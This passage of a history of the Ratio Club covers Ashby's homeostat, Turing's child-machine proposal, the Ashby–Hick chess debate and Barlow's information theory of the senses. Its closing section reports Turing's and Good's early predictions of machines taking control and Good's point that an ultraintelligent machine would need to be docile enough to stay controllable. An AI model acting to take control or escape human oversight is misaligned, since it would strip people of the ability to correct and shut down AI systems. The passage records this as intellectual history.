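Even if a stable setting exists, a random search may take far too long to reach it. Suppose a system has N parts, each with a 1/2 chance of being right on any trial, and all must be right at once. The chance of success is (1/2)^N, so the expected number of trials is 2^N. That is 16 trials for four parts and 1,024 for ten. For a thousand parts, at one trial a second, the search would take about 3 × 10^291 centuries.

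Ashby made this calculation himself and wrote that success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure. A homeostat with as many units as the brain has nerve cells would never adapt. Hywel Williams later simulated homeostats of different sizes and found that the time they took to stabilize depended on the number of units and how tight the limits were.

Ashby's answer was that the parts need not all come right at once. If each part keeps a good setting once it has found one, the times are completely different:

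| How a thousand parts settle | Expected time at one trial a second |
|---|---|
| All at the same moment | About 3 × 10^291 centuries |
| One after another | 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes |
| Separately, all searching at once | About 11 seconds |

The second figure comes from a thousand parts at two trials each. The third is short because about half of the remaining parts settle in each second. Ashby's printed figures for these two cases, about eight minutes and half a second, are too low, but his conclusion does not depend on them. He compared the process to the growth of a crystal. Billions of molecules would never fall into place together by chance, but they can join the crystal one at a time.

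Separate parts are also a problem, because many of an animal's actions depend on one another. The tongue and the jaw, for example, have to move together or the teeth will bite the tongue. Ashby therefore proposed parts that are connected only some of the time. While a variable stays constant, it passes on no changes, so the parts on either side of it can adapt separately. He gave the example of learning to drive. A learner swerves when changing gear, but a skilled driver can change gear without affecting the steering.

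This was also meant to remedy the homeostat's poor memory. When it adapted to a second environment, it usually lost its adaptation to the first and had to start again from nothing on returning there, whereas a child can learn two times three without forgetting two times two.

Ashby tried to build a machine along these lines, called DAMS (Dispersive and Multi-stable System), with many randomly connected parts. He demonstrated it to the club in May 1955, when the members visited his hospital and could also see the homeostat. Woodward remembered a possibly apocryphal story that an engineering firm, puzzled by the order for random connections, telephoned the hospital to check that Dr Ashby was not a patient. Husbands and Holland say that Ashby never developed DAMS far enough to demonstrate his theories fully, so his answer to the problem of scale remained mostly a calculation.

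### The two machines compared

Pickering describes the homeostat as a model of the adaptive brain. The tortoise was a model of something else, the variety of behaviour that a few fixed connections can produce. The two machines differ on almost every point:

| | Tortoise | Homeostat |
|---|---|---|
| What it holds steady | Nothing strictly; it steers towards light and, by Walter's account, away from very bright light | The positions of its four magnets |
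| What changes | Which of its four fixed patterns of behaviour is active | The directions and strengths of its own connections |
| Does it move about? | Yes | No; only the magnets move |
| Where its environment is | In the room: lamps, obstacles and other tortoises | In some of its own units, or in the operator's interventions |
| What would count as learning | A lasting new response to a signal, for which Walter had to add CORA | Keeping a new setting that restores stability |

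The homeostat had no sense organs, but Ashby could still call one of its units the animal and the others its world, because he treated an organism and its surroundings as a single system and thought the line between them was partly a matter of convenience. He compared reversing a connection to moving a rat from a maze with food on the right to one with food on the left. The comparison works mathematically, but a tortoise had to deal with a real room, including anything in it that Walter had not anticipated.

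The two machines also learned in different ways. Ashby trained the homeostat to move magnet 2 in the opposite direction when he pushed magnet 1. If magnet 2 moved in the same direction, he "punished" the machine by forcing magnet 3 past its limit, which made the uniselectors step. After two punishments magnet 2 moved as he wanted, and it did so again in the next two tests.

Ashby distinguished this kind of training from Pavlov's experiments, in which the dog's response has no effect on whether it gets the food. CORA was Pavlovian in this sense, because nothing the tortoise did affected the signals Walter gave it. An animal can both record which signals come together and change its behaviour according to the consequences, but the homeostat did only the second.

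Walter jokingly named Ashby's machine *M. sopora*, and the table of contents of *The Living Brain* lists it under that name just before *M. speculatrix*. The name comes from the Latin word for sleep and suits a machine that stays at rest until somebody disturbs it. The joke was friendly, as the two men worked near each other and had known each other since before the club. In the preface to *Design for a Brain*, Ashby thanks Walter and Frederick Golla of the Burden for "much helpful criticism", but he does not say what it was.

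According to Husbands and Holland, the planned subject of Walter's November 1952 talk on Ashby's book was "Mechanisms for Adaptive Behaviour". He was to discuss how far man-made devices could simulate learning, and especially the issues that the book raised. Hick spoke the same evening on the design of randomising devices, a subject close to his old objection. Husbands and Holland do not report what Walter said about the book, or whether Ashby replied.

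### A homeostat that moves

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby imagined a machine that would have combined the homeostat with the tortoise. It was a mobile ultrastable system with its limits set so that it would seek bright light. With a red filter in front of its receptor, it would seek red places, and with a green filter, it would seek green ones. Its goal would depend on its limits and on what reached its sensors, and nobody would have to design the steering.

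Battle built such a robot at the University of the West of England in Bristol. It had four photocells and two motors, with a simulated homeostat unit driving each motor. The units had no direct connection, so one could affect the other only by moving the robot, which changed the light reaching the photocells. If the light fell below a minimum or a motor unit reached its limit, the robot changed its settings at random. It checked every three seconds, and Battle counted a setting as stable if it lasted a full minute.

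The robot found many stable settings, but in many of them it just spun on the spot, because staying in one place is often the easiest way to keep the light constant. The most interesting setting made it drive backwards in a circle around the lamp, about once every 6.7 seconds.

Battle concludes that the experiments validate Ashby's idea. They confirm that an ultrastable system can find a way to keep a robot within range of a light. They are weaker evidence that such a system would seek the light, because Battle had programmed a separate routine to bring the robot back whenever it strayed too far. A tortoise explored because Walter had wired it to keep moving and scanning, whereas Battle's robot kept any setting that held it within its limits, even one that only made it spin.

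## Turing, Barlow and the arguments about brains, machines and learning

If Ashby had taken Turing's advice, he could have tried his theory without building a homeostat. In 1946 he wrote to the director of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to ask whether the ACE, a digital computer that Turing was helping to design there, would be suitable for modelling brain-like mechanisms. The letter reached Turing, who replied in about the third week of November. According to ashby.info, an online archive of Ashby's work, this was their first contact. Turing wrote that he was more interested in using the ACE to model the brain than in practical computing. He advised Ashby to experiment on it "instead of building a special machine", and offered to help.

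### A homeostat inside a computer

Turing based his advice on a result he had published in 1936, that a single machine can do the work of any other computing machine if its memory holds a description of that machine. The ACE's wiring would stay the same, and only the stored numbers would change. Turing told Ashby that this would work even if brains learn by growing new connections, because the computer could store the connections as data and alter them.

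Such a program would use a few lines of arithmetic in place of the coils, relays and stepping switches, as the two-magnet model described earlier illustrates. With a = 2, b = 1 and both magnets starting one unit from the centre, the program works out how fast each magnet is moving, advances it by a tenth of a time unit, and repeats. After one step x is 1.10 and y is still 1.00. After two steps they are 1.19 and 1.01, and the magnets are drifting outwards. When one of them passes its limit, the program picks a new value of a from a stored list.

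The collaboration came to nothing because the ACE was so late. According to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, from the start Turing thought he was building a brain, while his employers wanted one computer to serve the whole country. Husbands and Holland blame the NPL's management for failing to get the machine built. Turing left for Manchester in 1948, and a pilot version of the ACE was not ready until mid-1950, two years after the homeostat.

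In June 1948, with the homeostat already working, Ashby convinced himself in his notebook that the ACE could do the same job. He later told Turing so in a letter summarised on the Archives Hub. He also asked in the letter whether Turing was coming to a meeting on control mechanisms at the Burden on 7 May. Turing answered that he had not yet read Wiener's book. The book had come out in autumn 1948, so the exchange probably took place in spring 1949, a few months before the club began.

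Turing was right in principle, and Hywel Williams eventually simulated homeostats as Turing had proposed. But Ashby would have had to wait years for a computer.

### Educating a digital computer

In the 1946 letter Turing had also said he hoped to make the ACE try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them, much as Ashby described. He returned to machine learning in his second talk to the club, "Educating a Digital Computer", on 7 December 1950. Good apologised afterwards for being too vociferous. Bates described the meeting in a letter to Walter two days later, which suggests that Walter had missed it.

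The talk covered the same ground as "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the paper Turing had published in *Mind* that October. The paper is best known for the Turing test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. Its last part discusses how to produce a machine that could pass. Turing estimated that sixty people might write the program by hand in fifty years. He wanted a quicker way, so he proposed writing a much simpler program, corresponding to a child's mind, and then teaching it.

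Part of the teaching would be by reward and punishment. A punishment would make the machine less likely to repeat whatever it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely to. Turing had worked out one mechanism for this in a report for the NPL in 1948:

1. The machine has a table of what to do in each situation, with many of the entries blank.
2. When it reaches a blank, it chooses an action at random, carries it out and enters it in the table provisionally.
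3. A "pain" signal deletes all the provisional entries, so the machine will choose again next time.
4. A "pleasure" signal makes them permanent.

Turing admitted in *Mind* that he had taught one child machine a few things, but by methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He added that teaching by rewards and punishments alone is very slow, because the pupil can receive no more information than the number of signals allows. He therefore wanted the machine to understand instructions in some symbolic language as well.

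Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, the changes as mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who understood a weakness could choose a change likely to fix it. Langdon includes the paper in a bibliography of genetic programming, a later technique for breeding computer programs, and notes this comparison.

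Walter's CORA only linked signals that arrived together, and Ashby's homeostat only replaced one random setting with another. Turing's child machine was meant to keep behaviour that was rewarded, change behaviour that was punished, and follow instructions. Its designer could also improve it deliberately, which Ashby's theory of blind trials left out. But Turing had only a plan and a few unsatisfactory experiments, while Ashby had a working machine to show the club.

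### What the members wanted to settle

In May 1950 Ashby circulated a second list of topics, containing 28 questions. Several were about learning and prediction, including one on what principles must govern a machine that "has to work out its own formulae for prediction". He also asked whether noise plays a part in brain function, what can be deduced from optical illusions using information theory, and how far the faults of brains and machines can be described in the same terms. Other questions were how to reorganise the Civil Service on cybernetic lines and whether the members could agree about extra-sensory perception. The last topic on an earlier version of the list was the effect of alcohol on control and communication, "with practical work".

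The club took up a fair number of these topics. Pringle spoke on noise in the nervous system that September, and Bates on telepathy the following July. Good once brought the director of the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking organisation, to a meeting on probability where the members discussed experiments in extra-sensory perception at length. Turing also took telepathy seriously, and in *Mind* he called the statistical evidence for it overwhelming.

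### Digital or analogue?

Question 17 asked which brain processes are analogue and which are digital. A digital machine works with separate values, such as 0 and 1, while an analogue machine uses quantities that vary continuously, like the currents in the homeostat. The case for a digital brain was that a nerve fibre either fires an impulse or does not. McCulloch and Pitts had built their 1943 theory on this, treating nerve cells as on-off logical elements.

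MacKay had worked on analogue computing during the war, and he disliked the newspapers' talk of "electronic brains". He later recalled being convinced that the brain was not a digital computer, but he did not think it was an analogue computer in the usual sense either. He said that wondering what else it could be started his "slippery slope into brain research". In a 1951 article he complained that comparing brains with the calculating machines of the day had obscured the better question of how far any artefact could behave in ways we regard as characteristic of a human mind.

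Barlow told Husbands in *An Interview with Horace Barlow* that he remembered a lot of discussion of the subject. He said the general view was that if the brain was digital, it was not digital in the way computers are. All-or-nothing impulses protect a message, since a slightly weakened impulse still counts as an impulse. But a computer can use 0 and 1 equally often, so that each carries the same amount of information, whereas a nerve cell may be silent most of the time.

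By Shannon's measure, an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so rarer events carry more. When 0 and 1 are equally likely, each carries one bit. But if a nerve cell fires in only one of every hundred short intervals, an impulse carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and a silent interval carries about 0.014. The average is only 0.08 bits per interval, and the impulses supply about four-fifths of it.

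Turing's paper in *Mind* shows why this argument mattered less to him. He accepted that the nervous system is not a digital machine, since a small change in the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell may greatly affect what the cell does. But he argued that a digital computer could imitate a continuous machine closely enough to deceive an interrogator. If an analogue machine gave slightly inaccurate values for π, for instance, the computer could choose at random among similar values. Whether the brain is digital is therefore a separate question from whether a digital computer can do what a brain does, and MacKay mainly complained that people confused the two.

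Turing was also interested in how loosely the brain seemed to be wired. Barlow remembered him describing groups of hundreds of nerve cells as "more like a tree than a horse". A horse's legs grow in fixed places, but nothing determines exactly where a tree will branch.

### Can a chess machine beat its designer?

If brains are partly random, the randomness might be useful. Ashby and Hick disagreed about this in print, using chess as their example.

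Members had been thinking about chess machines for some time. In *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, Slater (1950) considered how to reduce a skilled player's subtle concepts to something a computer could use. One measure was mobility, roughly the number of moves open to a player. In the *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, F. L. Stumpers reported a conversation in which he and the former world champion Max Euwe doubted that even a complicated machine would play better than an average club player.

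Ashby was more interested in whether a machine could play better than the person who designed it. A common objection was that a machine can contain only what its designer puts into it. Turing had discussed a similar objection in *Mind*, tracing it to Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

In April 1950 Ashby recorded in his journal an argument in the club with Gold and Pringle about how much information is needed to specify a machine, and therefore how much an animal's genes must contain. Gold refuted Ashby's reasoning by saying that a single bit could produce the most complicated organisation "once the producing machinery has been set up", just as one switch can start a whole factory.

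Ashby's paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?", appeared in *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1952. He argued that a machine can get information from a random process as well as from its designer. Evolution produces new designs from random mutations, and natural selection keeps those that work. A chess machine could likewise vary its play at random and keep whatever wins, and it might arrive at a strategy its designer had never thought of.

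Hick denied in the same journal that random processes can supply information. He knew information theory well and had used it in his research on reaction times. He found that the time people take to choose rises with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, so going from two to four adds as much time as going from four to eight.

A small example shows where they differed. Suppose a player has four plausible moves, exactly one of which wins, and the designer has no idea which. Identifying the winning move takes log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The machine tries the moves in random order, replaying the position each time, and learns only whether it has won:

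| Winning move comes up on | Bits from the failures | Bits from the win | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Second trial | 0.42 | 1.58 | 2 |
| Third trial | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fourth trial | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The machine always gets its 2 bits from the results of the games. It can try four moves in 24 different orders, so by Shannon's measure the random source produces log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, but none of this contains information about which move wins.

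Hick is therefore right that randomness contains no information about good chess. But Ashby's conclusion still holds, because the designer only has to give the machine the rules and a way to recognise a win, and the machine can learn the rest by playing. Ashby's term "source of information" covers both the variety in the trials and the knowledge gained by testing them, and the quarrel was largely about treating the two as one.

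As with the homeostat, the search is practical only if the machine can keep partial improvements. If it can recognise only complete success, a strategy that takes 100 bits to specify may need around 10³⁰ trials. Randomness can still help in such a search. *The role of randomness in cybernetic systems* (Gaines, 1974) describes a control problem that a simple device can solve by acting partly at random, but that no device with a fixed number of internal states can solve without randomness. This supports Ashby's view that random processes are useful, though it does not make them a source of knowledge.

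The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who helped found the mathematical theory of natural selection, also joined the debate in the journal. Husbands and Holland do not say which side he took. The Wellcome Collection's *Ashby, W R*, a catalogue entry for a file of Bates's club papers, lists an exchange about the article in May 1953, so the argument had lasted about a year.

The answer to the question in Ashby's title has proved to be yes. By 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a draughts program that learned to play better than he did. Chess took longer, and Barlow said that everyone in the club had expected a computer to beat a grandmaster much sooner than one did.

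### What Barlow took from the club

Barlow was a doctoral student under Adrian when the club began. Shannon's papers were hard to find in Britain, and Barlow first saw them when Bates sent him copies with his invitation to join. They gave him something new to trace through the nervous system besides impulses and chemistry: information, which he could define and which obviously mattered to what the brain does. Many physiologists thought this was airy nonsense. Barlow learned the theory mainly from Woodward's talks, and how to separate signals from noise from conversations with Gold.

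MacKay, a member of the club, argued in his introductory talk that Shannon's measure was insufficient because a single number could not describe information adequately. By that measure, the results of two coin tosses carry one bit each, even if a fortune depends on only one of them. MacKay went on to develop a theory that took account of meaning and context.

Barlow's best-known work of the period was on the frog's retina. He suspected that earlier measurements had overestimated the area to which each retinal cell responds, because areas that large could not account for how well frogs see. Adrian advised him not to try to prove a clever man wrong, but Barlow persisted. He placed an electrode on the retina, shone spots of light of different sizes on it, and measured the sensitivity of the ganglion cells, which send the eye's signals to the brain. As the spot grew beyond a certain size, a cell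 became less sensitive, because light on the surrounding area inhibited it. This was the first account of such inhibition in a vertebrate retina.

Some cells in the frog's eye responded best to a small moving object. In his 1953 paper, Barlow suggested that these cells act as fly detectors, so that the eye itself begins to pick out what the frog needs to catch. He traced this idea to the animal behaviour researchers Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen. He attributed the careful measurements to his interest in signals and noise and to Rushton's example. Only part of the paper can therefore be credited to the club.

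The club's influence is clearer in Barlow's next theory, that the senses remove redundancy from their messages. Suppose two neighbouring receptors are each equally likely to detect light or dark, and agree nine times out of ten. Sending their signals separately takes 2 bits, but together the signals carry only about 1.47 bits of information, because the second is usually predictable from the first. A more efficient code would send the first signal and use the second channel only when the two differ, leaving that channel silent 90 per cent of the time. Barlow suggested that the nervous system recodes its messages in this way at successive stages, until they are compact enough to handle.

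Barlow first presented the theory in 1955 at a series of meetings on animal behaviour, and again at the Teddington symposium in 1958. He did not remember giving a talk on it at the club. When he tried to discuss it with MacKay, MacKay said he had thought of it himself years before. But Barlow believed the club's earlier discussions had shaped the theory, and he later saw much of his work "as flowing from those evening meetings".

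Barlow's theory was plausible only if most of the enormous number of cells in the cortex seldom fired. Otherwise the cortex would have far more capacity than compact messages require. But when researchers began recording from awake, active monkeys, they found cells in one visual area that fired at high rates much of the time. Barlow admitted that he had probably held on to his theory for too long, and he came to think that the brain exploits redundancy instead of removing it. In the example of the two receptors, their usual agreement is a fact about the world, and a brain that knows this can notice when something unusual happens. In 2001 he and Tony Gardner-Medwin showed that extra redundancy can make learning more efficient, because it reduces the overlap between different patterns of activity.

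### Danger from machines

The surviving record contains very little about whether intelligent machines might be dangerous. None of Ashby's 28 questions is about this. The only relevant title is "Perils of Self-awareness in Machines", a talk MacKay gave on 11 December 1952. It is unclear from the title whether he meant perils to people, perils to the machine or logical problems in the idea of a machine that describes itself.

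Outside the club, members did discuss the danger that machines might take control. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Turing said that once machines could think they would soon outstrip us, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In a BBC talk that May, he imagined people keeping the machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that even then we would feel greatly humbled. Goncalves (2020) remarks that the future Turing predicted can be read as a dystopia as much as a utopia. Turing made these statements within a year or so of his talk to the club on educating a computer, so he may have said something similar there, but no record of it is known.

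Good gave his warning in 1965, ten years after the club's regular meetings ended. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

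In an essay on cybernetics, Walter described Wiener's worry about a different danger, which was what people would do with the machines. He wrote that the field's military uses repelled Wiener as strongly as its benefits to human biology attracted him.
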